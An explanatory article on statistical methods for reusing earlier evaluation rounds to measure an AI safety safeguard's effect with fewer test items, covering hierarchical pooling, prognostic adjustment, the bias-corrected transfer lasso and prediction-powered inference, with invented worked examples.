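Gu and colleagues point out that work on historical borrowing has focused on control data, because treatments usually differ between trials. An AI developer, however, may well have already run a randomized test of the same safeguard on the old version. The evaluator can then borrow the difference between the arms instead of the control scores.

Borrowing the old effect is safer than borrowing the old control rate because anything that moves both arms equally cancels out. If the new version's compliance rate is 6 percentage points lower in both arms, the old control rate is wrong by 6 points but the old effect is still right. The FDA likewise judges that, in drug trials, borrowing from randomized comparisons typically needs fewer and more plausible assumptions than borrowing historical controls. Its guidance cites REBYOTA, a treatment for recurrent gut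 infection approved in 2022, whose final trial formally included data from an earlier placebo-controlled study.

What the evaluator must assume is that the safeguard works about equally well on both versions. A hierarchical model expresses "about equally" in numbers. It treats the effect in each round as a draw from a common distribution:

estimated effect in round j = τⱼ + sampling error, with τⱼ = μ + uⱼ

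Here μ is the typical effect across versions, and uⱼ is how far version j's effect departs from it. If the departures are always zero, all rounds estimate the same effect and the analyst should pool them completely. If the departures can be of any size, the old round provides no information about the new version's effect. Between these extremes, the analyst can use partial pooling, which moves the new estimate part of the way towards the old one.

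Suppose the safeguard cut the old version's compliance from 26% to 14%, an effect of −12 points with a standard error of 2.3. The new round has 163 items per arm, half the number in the original plan, and returns −8 points with a standard error of 4.0. The results for the new version under three assumptions are:

| Assumed difference between the versions' true effects | Estimate for the new version | Standard error |
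|---|---|---|
| None | −11.0 | 2.0 |
| Standard deviation of 4 points | −9.7 | 3.0 |
| Unlimited | −8.0 | 4.0 |

Under the middle assumption, 326 new items give nearly the precision of 652. But the two rounds contain only one comparison between versions, which is far too little to estimate how much effects vary, so the result depends mostly on what the evaluator assumes about that variation.

The predicted effect also depends on the scale used to carry it over. The safeguard cut the old version's rate from 26% to 14%, which is a drop of 12 points, a 46% reduction in the rate and a 54% reduction in the odds. If the new version's rate is 20% without the safeguard, the same drop in points predicts a treated rate of 8%, the same proportional reduction predicts 10.8%, and the same reduction in odds predicts 10.4%. All three predictions assume that the safeguard "works alike" on both versions,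 but they imply effects of −12, −9.2 and −9.6 points. If the new version started at 5%, a 12-point drop would be impossible.

A safeguard's effect can also shrink if the developer trained the new version on the failures that the safeguard was meant to catch, because fewer of those failures remain. The old effect would then be an overestimate in the case where the evaluator most needs to know whether the safeguard still helps.

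Hierarchical models are already used in AI evaluation. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework and software for them from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The framework accounts for the nested structure of evaluation data, in which repeated answers belong to items, items to subdomains and subdomains to domains. Often, several language models are given the same tests. For yes-or-no scores, the framework models the log-odds of success as a sum of terms for these levels. Partial pooling lets a low score on one reasoning test inform the estimate for another, and Luettgau and colleagues recommend it particularly when an evaluation has fewer than 20 data points.

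An evaluator could add a term for the safeguard and let it vary by version, but letting it vary by harm category within the new round would be easier to defend. The evaluator can learn much more about how effects vary from ten categories than from two versions, and pooling across categories requires no assumption about the old model. But this pooling mainly makes the estimate for each category more precise and does little for the estimate of the overall effect.

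The limit on power also applies to borrowing effects. *Bayesian methods* describes the planned analysis of TIGRIS, a sepsis trial that uses the results of an earlier trial, EUPHRATES, to form a prior that favours the treatment. The investigators concede that if the treatment does nothing, their analysis has a greater than 5% chance of concluding that it helps, and that a stricter threshold would cancel the gain in power.

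### Using old results only as predictions

The remaining option makes no assumption about the new version's compliance rate or the safeguard's effect. The evaluator uses old results to give each prompt a predicted score, f, before assigning it to an arm. For a prompt from the old round, f might be the share of earlier runs in which the model gave harmful help. For a new prompt, it might come from a model fitted to the old results. The evaluator then subtracts f from each actual score and compares the arms:

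adjusted estimate = (treated average of Y − f) − (control average of Y − f)

Rearranging the terms gives

adjusted estimate = (treated average of Y − control average of Y) − (treated average of f − control average of f)

Under random assignment, the difference in Y between the arms equals the true effect on average. Every prompt also has the same chance of entering the treated arm, so the difference in f averages zero over repeated assignments. The adjusted estimate therefore also equals the true effect on average. In a stratified test, the same argument applies within each stratum.

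The proof holds even if f is inaccurate. If the old version complied with 26% of requests and the new one complies with 20%, the predictions are 6 points too high on average, but the evaluator subtracts the same excess from both arms. The predictions could even rank the prompts backwards without biasing the result. But assignment must not affect f. For example, the length of the new reply might predict harmful help very well, but the safeguard may change that length, so subtracting a prediction based on it could remove part of the effect.

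The protection also disappears if predictions replace measurements. An evaluator who skipped the control arm and compared the treated items with their predicted scores would wrongly conclude that a useless safeguard cut harm by 6 points. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about "digital twins", which are AI predictions of the outcome a person would have had in the other arm. Estimates that use them in place of measured outcomes are biased unless the predictions are right on average.

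What good predictions do is reduce noise. If the treated arm happens to receive more of the dangerous prompts, its average of f will be higher, and the subtraction corrects for the imbalance. The evaluator can also multiply f by a slope, b, which says how much the actual score tends to rise when the prediction rises. The variance of one adjusted score is

Var(Y − bf) = Var(Y) − 2b Cov(Y, f) + b² Var(f)

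The variance is smallest when b = Cov(Y, f)/Var(f), the ordinary regression slope. It is then Var(Y)(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between scores and predictions and ρ² is the share of the variance in scores that the predictions explain.

The evaluator can estimate the slope from the new round by regressing the score on the treatment and the prediction. Using the same data to estimate both the slope and the effect introduces a small bias, which vanishes as the number of items grows. But when the predictions are useless, the slope falls towards zero and the estimate approaches the plain difference between the arms. Arbour and colleagues call this a "do no harm" property. A slope fixed in advance does not have this property and can increase the variance, although it cannot bias the estimate.

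Statisticians have long used this idea under several names. In 2013, Deng and colleagues at Microsoft introduced CUPED ("controlled experiment using pre-experiment data") for online experiments. To test whether a new web page increases visits, an analyst adjusts each user's visits during the experiment for that user's visits before it. Medical statisticians often adjust for a prognostic score instead, which is a patient's predicted outcome without the treatment. In PROCOVA (prognostic covariate adjustment), the analyst trains the prediction model on earlier patients and includes its score in the new trial's regression. Arbour and colleagues show that regression adjustment is equivalent to a version of CUPED, and recommend it for AI predictions too. An earlier evaluation round could serve as the pre-experiment data or the earlier patients.

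Predictions can add power even though Kopp-Schneider and colleagues proved that borrowing cannot. Their theorem compares borrowing with the best test of the new data. If the evaluator sees only how many replies in each arm were harmful, the best test is the ordinary comparison of two rates. Once each prompt has a known history, that comparison ignores information and a better test exists. The evaluator uses the old results to decide which differences between prompts to discount, not as evidence of whether the safeguard works.

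### How many items predictions save

In the invented example with two harm categories, the variance within strata contributed 0.4700 to the total and the unequal effects contributed 0.0036. Predictions shrink only the variance within strata. If they explain 30% of it in each arm, the total is 0.7 × 0.4700 + 0.0036 = 0.3326, and the evaluator needs 7.85 × 0.3326 / 0.08², or about 410 items instead of 580. If the safeguard's effect varies with the predicted risk, a small additional term would raise this figure by one or two items.

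An explained share of 30% is optimistic compared with results in other fields. Arbour and colleagues cite a review of eight large social experiments in which adjustment reduced the variance by a median of about 25%. They also cite a comparison of 50 biomedical trials in which the median reduction was 13% for continuous outcomes and 5% for yes-or-no outcomes. At 5%, the invented example would still need about 550 items. Predictions in those trials were mostly based on general characteristics of people, whereas an evaluator may have earlier results on the same prompts. That should help, but yes-or-no scores remain hard to predict.

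One old run per prompt is a surprisingly weak predictor. Suppose that 30% of the variance within strata comes from differences in risk between prompts, that these risks are the same in both versions, and that the rest is chance variation between runs. Perfect knowledge of the risks would explain 30% of the variance. But a single old result is itself a noisy measurement. Its correlation with the new result is only 0.3, so it explains 0.3², or 9%. With K old runs per prompt, the explained share is

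S² / [S + (1 − S)/K]

where S is the share that perfect knowledge would explain. Five old runs per prompt give 20%, and ten give 24%. The evaluator would need about 530 new items with one old run per prompt and about 440 with ten. A developer who expects to reuse a round therefore has a reason to run each prompt several times, even though repeated runs are an inefficient way to measure the current version. Arbour and colleagues likewise advise adjusting for predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no predictions.

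An evaluator also has to decide whether to take the slope, as well as the predictions, from old rounds. In *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) studied a related problem, in which an evaluator has automatic scores for every item and human scores for only a few. They proved that, in large samples, using other tasks to shift or rescale the automatic scores is no better than choosing the scale on the current task. Other tasks help only if they reveal a curved relationship between the automatic and human scores. As with random assignment, the result is valid even if the tasks are not similar.

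This suggests that an evaluator with a single prediction per prompt can estimate the slope from the new round alone. The case for borrowing slopes is stronger when the evaluator has dozens or hundreds of covariates and too few new items to estimate a slope for each. Gu and colleagues address this setting with a penalized regression.

### The limit for rare failures

Predictions help least in the evaluations that need the most items. Let q be the chance that the model gives harmful help on a given prompt, and let p be the average of q over all prompts. The variance of a yes-or-no score is p(1 − p). Even a perfect predictor can predict only q, so it explains at most the variance of q, which is the average of q², minus p².

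Now suppose no prompt has a risk above r. Then q² is never more than r × q, so the average of q² is at most rp, and the variance of q is at most rp − p² = p(r − p). Dividing by p(1 − p) gives

explained share ≤ (r − p)/(1 − p)

If the average risk is 1% and no prompt has a risk above 5%, predictions can explain at most 0.04/0.99, or about 4%, of the variance in outcomes. This limit holds for any prediction method and any amount of old data. Comparing a risk of 1% with one of 0.5% takes about 9,300 items, and even perfect predictions of each prompt's risk would save fewer than 400 of them.

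Predictions can explain more only if some prompts are much riskier than the average. For predictions to explain 30% of the variance when the average risk is 1%, the bank must include prompts with a risk of at least 31%. A few prompts that reliably make the model fail would be enough, provided they also make the new version fail.

When failures are rare, an evaluator may gain more by using old results to choose the prompts. The 4% limit is reached when a fifth of the prompts have a 5% risk and the rest have none. If the safeguard halves that risk, an evaluator who tests only the risky fifth must detect a drop from 5% to 2.5%, which takes about 1,800 items instead of 9,300. Multiplying the result by one fifth gives the effect over all prompts. This works only if the other prompts are safe on the new version. In case they aren't, the evaluator can give every prompt some chance of selection and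 weight the results by the inverse of that chance, though this reduces the saving.

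## The bias-corrected transfer estimator, step by step

Suppose the evaluator in the invented example recorded 100 covariates for each request, including its language, its length and dozens of markers for styles of attack. The new round has 410 requests, split equally between two harm categories and two arms, so each arm of each category has about 100. With about as many slopes as requests, ordinary regression can fit the scores almost exactly, including their chance variation, so the slopes are useless for adjustment.

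In the larger old round, the developer tested the old version on 600 requests in each arm, 300 from each category. Gu, Liu and Ma's method takes slopes from the old round, corrects them with the new round, and uses the corrected slopes to adjust the new comparison. The formulas and numbers below come from their 2024 preprint. The abstract of the 2026 version in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* describes the same algorithm, theory and variance estimator.

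### What the lasso does

Ordinary regression chooses the slopes that make the squared prediction errors as small as possible. The lasso adds a penalty for large slopes and minimizes

average squared error + λ × (sum of the absolute slopes)

where λ sets the size of the penalty. A covariate gets a non-zero slope only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty costs, so many of the hundred slopes end up at exactly zero. This works well when only a few covariates matter, a situation that statisticians call sparsity. Analysts usually choose λ by cross-validation, which means fitting the model to part of the data with several values of λ and keeping the one that best predicts the rest.

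With a single covariate, the lasso moves the ordinary slope towards zero by λ/(2v), where v is the covariate's variance, and stops if it reaches zero. Suppose half the requests in a category ask the model to play a character. A marker for role-play then has a variance of 0.25, so with λ = 0.05 the lasso moves its slope by 0.10. If the model complies with role-play requests 26 percentage points more often than with others, the ordinary slope is 0.26, and the lasso reduces it to 0.16. It would reduce any slope between −0.10 and 0.10 to zero.

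The shrinkage protects against noise. With about 100 requests, chance alone typically moves the role-play slope by about 9 points. But the lasso also weakens real slopes and discards small ones, which makes the adjustment less effective.

### The four steps

The first three steps apply separately to each cell, meaning each combination of a stratum and an arm. The invented example has four cells. Y is an item's score, X is its list of covariates, and Ȳ and X̄ are their averages in the cell. X·b is the sum of the covariates, each multiplied by its slope.

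The first step is a lasso on the source data. With m source items in the cell, the old slopes bˢ are the values of b that minimize

(1/m) Σ [ (Y − Ȳ) − (X − X̄)·b ]² + λₛ Σ |bⱼ|

This formula subtracts the cell averages, so the old compliance rate drops out. The old slopes describe how compliance varied between requests, regardless of its overall level.

The second step estimates a correction, d, from the target data. With n꜀ target items in the cell, d minimizes

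(1/n꜀) Σ [ (Y − Ȳ) − (X − X̄)·(bˢ + d) ]² + λ Σ |dⱼ|

The penalty now applies to changes from the old slopes. Each slope therefore stays at its old value, rather than at zero as in an ordinary lasso, unless moving it improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty.

The third step adds the two to get the corrected slopes, b = bˢ + d. The table shows invented slopes for three markers in the control arm of the severe category. Each marker applies to half the requests, the markers are uncorrelated, and λ is 0.05 throughout.

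| Marker | Old slope | Ordinary slope in the new round | Correction | Corrected slope | Lasso on the new round alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Not in English | 0.20 | 0.04 | −0.06 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Over 200 words | 0 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For role-play, the old and new slopes differ by 0.04, below the threshold of 0.10, so the estimator keeps the old slope. For requests in other languages, they differ by 0.16, so the correction moves the old slope toward the new one by 0.06, the amount above the threshold. A lasso on the new round alone would have removed much of the role-play slope and set the language slope to zero.

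The fourth step puts the corrected slopes into the stratified comparison:

estimated effect = Σ wₖ { [Ȳₖ₁ − (X̄ₖ₁ − X̄ₖ)·bₖ₁] − [Ȳₖ₀ − (X̄ₖ₀ − X̄ₖ)·bₖ₀] }

Here wₖ is stratum k's share of the items, the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for the treated and control arms, and X̄ₖ is the covariate average over both arms of the stratum. Each bracket is an arm's average score, adjusted to what it would have been if that arm had received a typical mix of requests.

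Suppose that in the severe category, role-play requests make up 55% of the control arm and 45% of the treated arm, instead of 50% of each. The control arm has 5 points too many, so with a slope of 0.30, its average falls by 1.5 points, from 36.5% to 35.0%. The treated arm has 5 points too few, so with a slope of 0.18, its average rises by 0.9 points, from 20.1% to 21.0%. The estimated effect in this category changes from −16.4 to −14.0 points. Without the adjustment, the safeguard would look better than it is because the treated arm had fewer role-play requests. The numbers are chosen so that the adjustment recovers the true effect exactly, but in a real round other chance variation would remain.

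*Lasso adjustments of treatment effect estimates in randomized experiments* (2015) gives a medical example. In the PAC-man trial, the control group happened to have a higher predicted risk of death at the start. That group would have had worse outcomes even if the treatment did nothing, so the adjustment lowers the estimated benefit.

### What "bias" means here

Gu and colleagues call the difference between the true new slopes and the true old slopes the bias, written δ. The correction d estimates δ. The word "bias" may mislead readers, because δ measures how much the relationship between covariates and outcomes has changed, not an error in the estimated treatment effect.

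The two are separate because the fourth step multiplies every slope by a chance imbalance, X̄ₖ₁ − X̄ₖ or X̄ₖ₀ − X̄ₖ. These imbalances average to zero, so wrong slopes fixed before the round don't bias the estimate, just as wrong predictions don't. The correction uses the new scores, however, so it introduces the small bias that comes with estimating any slope in the new round. This bias becomes negligible in large samples if the estimated slopes converge quickly enough.

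### What must match between the rounds

The method requires both rounds to have the same arms, strata and covariates. In the invented example, the old round must have tested the same safeguard, used the same two harm categories and recorded the same 100 features. The rounds may assign items by different methods or in different proportions. Gu and colleagues give the example of Covidicus, a trial in critically ill COVID-19 patients. Its researchers studied dexamethasone using data from Recovery, another trial that had tested the drug.

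Because the covariates must be identical in both rounds, an evaluator needs at least two earlier rounds to transfer the slope of a covariate based on earlier results. Suppose one covariate in the new round is how often the previous version complied with each request. To learn its slope from the old round, the evaluator needs the same covariate there, which means results from the version before that.

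The theorems also assume that the source items are independent of the target items, which is not true if an evaluator runs the same prompts in both rounds. Random assignment still prevents slopes fixed in advance from biasing the estimated effect, but the theorems on precision no longer apply exactly.

Other assumptions are technical. The covariates must be bounded, and none can be an almost exact combination of the others. Scores must have finite variance but need not be linearly related to the covariates. Yes-or-no scores therefore qualify, although a linear adjustment may miss some of what the covariates could predict.

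Finally, the source data must be much larger than the target data. In theory, the ratio should grow without limit. Gu and colleagues used four times as many source units as target units in their simulations, and the invented example has about three times as many.

### The similarity condition

The two-stage fit and the measure of similarity come from Trans-Lasso. Li, Cai and Li (2020) developed this method in *Transfer Learning for High-dimensional Linear Regression* to predict gene expression in one human tissue using data from other tissues. For each source, they add up the absolute values of the entries of δ. A source is useful if this sum is at most some small number h.

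Gu and colleagues apply the same measure to every cell:

Σⱼ |δⱼ| ≤ h in every stratum and arm

If the old slopes were exact and the ordinary slopes in the table were the true new slopes, the sum for those three markers would be 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.07 = 0.27. A small h can result from a large change in one slope or tiny changes in many.

The transfer method improves on the target-only lasso when

h < s √(log p / n)

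Here p is the number of covariates, n is the number of target items, and s is the number of relevant covariates, meaning those with a non-zero slope in at least one arm of the stratum on the new version. The logarithm is natural.

The right-hand side is the rate at which the total error in the target-only lasso's slopes shrinks as n grows. So the condition roughly requires the old slopes to be closer to the truth than those the evaluator could estimate from the new round alone. Dividing both sides by s shows that the average gap per relevant covariate must be smaller than √(log p / n).

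An evaluator can't use this as a numerical cut-off. With 100 covariates, √(log p / n) is 0.11 for all 410 requests and 0.21 for the roughly 100 requests in each cell. These values are equivalent in the theory, which ignores constant factors, but an average gap of 0.15 would be too large under the first and acceptable under the second. The value of h also depends on units. Measuring length in hundreds of words instead of single words makes its slope, and any gap in that slope, 100 times larger. Analysts commonly put covariates on the same scale before fitting a lasso, which at least makes the penalty apply to them equally.

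Li and colleagues proved how much a gap costs. With N source items, the squared error of their estimated slopes is of the order

s log p / (N + n) + min[ s log p / n, h √(log p / n), h² ]

The first term is the error that would remain if the old and new slopes were identical. The second is the error added by the difference between them. Li and colleagues also proved that, under their conditions, no method can achieve a better rate for all problems with the same s and h.

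Their version pools the source and target data in the first step. Gu and colleagues instead fit the source data alone, so the owner of the old data only has to share the slopes. They note that this helps protect patients' privacy. An AI developer could likewise give an outside evaluator a table of slopes without sharing harmful prompts or transcripts.

The rate applies to the version Li and colleagues call the "oracle", in which the analyst already knows which sources are useful. They also offer a version that tests different combinations of sources, including none, on held-out target data. Gu and colleagues use the oracle version, so the evaluator must decide whether the old round is similar enough.

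### Why the old data do not lower the limiting variance

Gu and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the transfer estimator follows a bell curve centred on the true effect, with the same variance as the target-only lasso. Even unlimited old data would not lower this variance, because it depends on how well the covariates predict the new outcomes when the slopes are known exactly.

The old data help by bringing the estimate close to that limit with fewer new items. The reason lies in the error that imperfect slopes leave behind. In each cell, it is the product of the covariate imbalance and the error in the slopes. The largest imbalance among p covariates is of the order √(log p / n). Leaving aside a factor that can grow very slowly, the summed error in the slopes is of the order

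s √(log p / n) for the target-only lasso

s √(log p / (N + n)) + h for the transfer method

Multiplying by the imbalance, and by √n to compare the result with ordinary sampling error, gives

s log p / √n for the target-only lasso

s log p / √(N + n) + h √(log p) for the transfer method

Each estimator reaches the limiting variance if its expression goes to zero. With similar old data, N + n replaces n, so the method can work with fewer target items or more relevant covariates. In the invented example, √(1,610/410) is about 2, so the transfer method could probably work with about twice as many relevant covariates. This is a rough guide, because the theory again ignores constants.

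Stratification alone needs 580 items. The figure of 410 assumes that covariate adjustment explains 30% of the variance within strata. If a lasso fitted only to the new round explained 15%, the evaluator would need about 490 items. That adjustment would save 90 items, and using the old round would save another 80. If only a few covariates mattered and the lasso on the new round already found them, the old round would save nothing.

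The term h √(log p) vanishes only if the total gap between the old and new slopes shrinks towards zero as the evaluation grows. But the gap between two particular model versions is fixed, however many prompts the evaluator runs, so no real pair of versions with different slopes meets this condition exactly. The theorem is best read as an approximation that works when the gap is small compared with the noise in the new round. If the slopes converge to other values instead, the effect estimate can still be valid, but its standard error needs a more general formula.

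### The standard error

The variance estimator extends the one for a stratified test:

V = Σ wₖ [ uₖ₁/π + uₖ₀/(1 − π) ] + Σ wₖ (τₖ − τ)² + Σ wₖ (bₖ₁ − bₖ₀)ᵀ Sₖ (bₖ₁ − bₖ₀)

The standard error of the effect is √(V/n). The first two sums are the same as in the stratified formula, except that each u is the variance of the residuals Y − X·b in a cell rather than of the scores. The share of items treated, π, may differ between strata.

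The third sum covers variation in the effect within strata. If role-play has a different slope in each arm, the safeguard works better on some requests than on others. Sₖ is the covariance matrix of the covariates, so this term is the variance of the predicted effect across items.

In the invented example, suppose the covariates explain 30% of the variance within strata. The first sum is then 0.7 × 0.4700 = 0.3290, and the second is 0.0036. If the slopes differ between arms only for role-play in the severe category, where they are 0.30 and 0.18, the third sum is 0.5 × 0.12² × 0.25 = 0.0018. The total is 0.3344, which with 410 requests gives a standard error of 2.9 percentage points, compared with 3.4 without covariate adjustment.

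This formula can give too small a standard error when the lasso has too few target items, because slopes that partly fit chance variation make the residuals on those same items too small. Old slopes are less prone to this because they come from other data. The correction brings back some of the risk, but less if the old slopes are already close to correct.

### The simulations

Gu and colleagues simulated trials with 300 target units, 1,200 source units and 100 covariates, repeating each setting 2,000 times. Block randomization within two strata assigned equal numbers of units to a control arm and two treated arms, so each arm had about 40 target units in the smaller stratum and 60 in the larger one. The number of relevant covariates ranged from 1 to 55.

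They tried three sizes of gap, which made the source slopes too large by about 5%, 12.5% or 25% on average. They compared the transfer method with three others: the stratified difference without further adjustment, the target-only lasso, and the old slopes without correction.

All four methods gave estimates with almost no bias. The transfer method was about as precise as the target-only lasso when few covariates were relevant, as the theory predicts, and more precise when many were. Estimates that used the old slopes without correction became less precise as the gap grew, and the correction recovered some of the lost precision.

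The target-only lasso's main problem was that its coverage fell sharply as the number of relevant covariates rose. Gu and colleagues suggest that overfitting caused this. Using the old slopes without correction kept coverage near 95% throughout. The transfer method's intervals were somewhat too wide with the smallest gap and covered about 95% with the middle one. With the largest gap, its coverage declined, but more slowly than the target-only lasso's.

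The middle setting also shows that the similarity condition is not a strict cut-off, since coverage was close to 95% even though the inequality, read literally, failed in both strata. The average gap per relevant covariate was about 0.25 in one stratum and 0.5 in the other, while √(log p / n) was 0.12 with all 300 target units.

In other simulations, the outcomes in one treated arm followed a curve in either the source or the target data, so the linear model was wrong for one dataset. The transfer method's confidence intervals still contained the true value about 95% of the time. Simulations with unequal allocation between arms gave results similar to those of the main simulations.

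These settings were favourable to covariate adjustment. In the main simulations, the outcomes were continuous, and ten relevant covariates would explain more than 98% of the variance within strata. Getting the slopes right matters much more in these simulations than in a safety test with yes-or-no scores, where explaining even 30% would be optimistic. The old slopes were also only mildly wrong, since each had the right sign but was somewhat too large.

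### The synthetic depression trial

Gu and colleagues also built a more realistic test from a trial of treatments for chronic depression. The trial compared nefazodone (a drug), CBASP (a form of psychotherapy), and the two combined. The outcome was the patient's final score on a standard depression scale. The researchers fitted a flexible curve to the real data to generate outcomes, then treated the combination as the control arm.

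The target population was patients with milder depression at the start, and the source population was those with more severe depression. Each of the 1,000 repetitions drew 300 target patients and 1,200 source patients. The analysis stratified by gender and used 135 covariates, made from eight patient characteristics and their squares, cubes and products. The table shows changes in variance relative to the stratified difference without further adjustment.

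| Method | Nefazodone: change in variance | Nefazodone: coverage | Psychotherapy: change in variance | Psychotherapy: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further adjustment | 0 | 95.6% | 0 | 95.4% |
| Uncorrected old slopes | +35% | 95.0% | −16% | 95.4% |
| Target-only lasso | −26% | 93.3% | −32% | 91.3% |
| Transfer with correction | −29% | 94.4% | −40% | 95.0% |

Most of the improvement came from adjusting for covariates, which the target-only lasso also does. Compared with that lasso, the transfer method reduced variance by only 5% for nefazodone and 12% for psychotherapy. If variance is inversely proportional to sample size, using the source data reduces the number of new patients needed by the same percentages.

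The improvement in coverage may matter more. For psychotherapy, the target-only lasso's intervals missed the true effect in 8.7% of repetitions instead of the intended 5%. With 1,000 repetitions, chance moves a coverage figure by about 0.7 points, so the transfer method's coverage of 94.4% and 95.0% is consistent with the 95% target.

Uncorrected old slopes made the nefazodone comparison less precise than it would have been with no adjustment, but the intervals were wide enough to reflect this. An evaluator who used such slopes would get a valid answer but waste part of the testing budget.

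The severe and mild patients came from the same trial and received the same treatments. The closest parallel in AI evaluation would be to borrow slopes from harder prompts tested on the same model version. A new version could differ from the old one in ways this trial does not represent.

### When the safeguard is new

A developer often wants to test a safeguard that no earlier version had. The old round then contains only a control arm, so it doesn't meet the requirement of identical arms. The old results can still help, because they show which requests were dangerous without the safeguard.

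*Transfer Learning for Meta-analysis Under Covariate Shift* studies the reverse problem, in which the new trial has a placebo arm but no treated arm. Analysts must then assume that the old treatment effect carries over, which placebo outcomes alone cannot confirm. An evaluator who is missing an arm in the old round does not need that assumption, because the new round has both arms and the old data affect only the precision of the estimate.

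The simplest solution is to use the transfer method for the control arm and a target-only lasso for the treated arm. Gu and colleagues' appendix supports mixing methods in this way by proving that the adjusted estimate is valid in large samples if the slopes in each arm converge quickly enough to fixed values, even if those values aren't the best ones. But the treated arm doesn't benefit from the old round, and its lasso may still overfit.

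Another option is to use the old control slopes in both arms. With half the items in each arm, the adjusted effect within a stratum is

(Ȳ₁ − Ȳ₀) − (X̄₁ − X̄₀)·(b₁ + b₀)/2

so only the average of the two arms' slopes matters. In the invented example, the safeguard cuts compliance by 40% in both harm categories. If it cuts every request's risk by 40%, the treated slopes are 0.6 times the control slopes, and the ideal average is 0.8 times the control slopes. Using the control slopes in both arms makes the adjustment 25% too strong. If the old slopes are otherwise right, this loses only 0.25², or about 6%, of the reduction in variance that ideal slopes would give.

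The loss is larger if the safeguard changes which requests are dangerous. If compliance in the treated arm no longer depended on the covariates, the ideal average would be half the control slopes. The adjustment would then be twice as strong as it should be, and the whole reduction would disappear.

To avoid this, the evaluator can combine the old control slopes into a single predicted risk for each request, as with a prognostic score, and estimate the weight on that prediction from the new round's data. Schuler reports that adjusting for such a score can reduce sample sizes by 10% to 30% when the score explains a clinically realistic share of the variance.

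Ma, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *Integrating Heterogeneous Information in Randomized Experiments*, offer a more general version. Ma is also one of the authors of the transfer method. Their approach can use predictions from historical trials with different treatments and does not require the old and new data to be similar. Their estimator is

estimated effect = stratified difference + (1/n) Σ ωᵢ rᵢ

For a treated item, rᵢ is the difference between its score and its cell's average, divided by the share of items treated in its stratum. For a control item, it is the same difference divided by the share of controls, with a minus sign. The weights ωᵢ stay as close to 1 as possible while balancing the predictions between the arms of each stratum. If the predictions already balance, every weight is 1, the rᵢ add up to zero, and the estimate is the ordinary stratified difference. If the treated arm received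 too many high-risk requests, those requests get less weight.

Shifting all the predictions or multiplying them by a constant does not change the result. So if the safeguard cuts every request's risk by 40%, accurately predicting the risk without the safeguard is enough to reach the lowest possible variance. Ma and colleagues also prove that adding predictions, even poor ones, cannot increase the variance in large samples.

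That guarantee is weaker with small samples, because every added prediction must balance in every stratum. The method therefore works better with a few predictions than with 100 separate covariates. The evaluator could run a lasso on the old controls and use its predicted risks, but a single score can only be rescaled as a whole. If the developer has fixed only the old version's weakness to role-play, the transfer method can correct that one slope, at least in the control arm. A single predicted risk would still be too high for every role-play request relative to other requests.

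## Savings measured on language models with results from earlier models

Most of the measurements on language models are of savings in estimating one model's score, not a safeguard's effect, and most use capability benchmarks, which test knowledge, reasoning or coding. The measured savings apply to a safety test only if old results predict harmful replies about as well as they predict wrong answers, which is far from certain.

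A single score also has no second arm to cancel the errors in old predictions, so the evaluator must remove them in another way.

### Residual correction

With residual correction, the evaluator tests a random sample of items, measures how wrong the predictions were on that sample, and adds the average error to the average prediction for the whole bank:

estimated score = (average of f over the bank) + (average of Y − f over the tested items)

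Here f is an item's predicted score and Y is its actual score. Machine-learning researchers usually call this prediction-powered inference, and statisticians call a more general version augmented inverse propensity weighting. Coefficient correction, the method of Gu and colleagues, instead adjusts the slopes before the evaluator uses them.

Suppose the evaluator in the invented example has a bank of 5,000 requests and wants only the new version's compliance rate without the safeguard. Predictions from the old round average 26% over the bank. The evaluator tests 400 randomly chosen requests, whose predictions average 27%, and the new version complies with 84 of them, or 21%. The predictions for the tested requests are 6 points too high on average, so the evaluator subtracts 6 points from 26% and estimates a compliance rate of 20%.

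The plain sample average would have been 21%, because the sample happened to contain slightly more dangerous requests than the bank. Filling in the 4,600 untested requests with their predictions would have given 25.5%. Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues (2026), in *CollabEval*, warn that although this shortcut can greatly reduce the variance, the bias in the predictions may then dominate the total error.

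Because the sample is random, its average prediction error matches the bank's over repeated draws, so poor predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. With a large bank, the variance is about Var(Y − f)/n, where n is the number of tested items.

Poor predictions can make that variance larger than the variance of a plain average. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) reports that when a cruder predictor replaced the original in an analysis of deforestation, the corrected method needed 40 labelled data points to reach significance and the classical method needed 35. A small set of unlabelled data can have the same effect. In an analysis of proteins with only 1,000 unlabelled data points, the corrected method needed 869 labelled ones and the classical method needed 652.

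The remedy, as in a randomized test, is to multiply f by a suitable slope, here in both parts of the formula. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) shows that a well-chosen slope guarantees a variance no larger than that of the plain average. With a large bank, the fraction of items saved is again about equal to the share of the variance that the predictions explain. In *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), formulas based on this relationship matched simulations closely, except with fewer than 20 labelled items.

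If the score is meant to describe a wider population, a finite bank reduces the saving, because the bank is itself a sample. The variance becomes

[p(1 − p)/n] × [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)]

where p is the average score, N is the size of the bank and ρ² is the explained share. With 400 tested requests in a bank of 5,000, predictions that explain 30% of the variance reduce it by 27.6%.

### When the new models are stronger than the old ones

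*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) is the most careful comparison of methods. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with complete results for at least 84 models. They treated some models as old and the rest as new, and gave each method a new model's answers to only 50 questions. They then measured how far each estimate was from the model's score on the full benchmark.

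A simple method tests the new model on a random sample of questions and estimates its full score from its answers, using a regression fitted to the old models' results. When the old and new models were chosen at random, this method's average error was 37.2% lower than that of a plain sample average. Trying 10,000 random sets of questions and keeping the best one increased the reduction only to 42.1%.

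*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) later improved on both versions. Its regression also accounts for pairs of questions, and its selection method picks questions that predict the full score without duplicating one another. The combined method had lower errors than competing methods with 30 old models, but performed poorly with very few.

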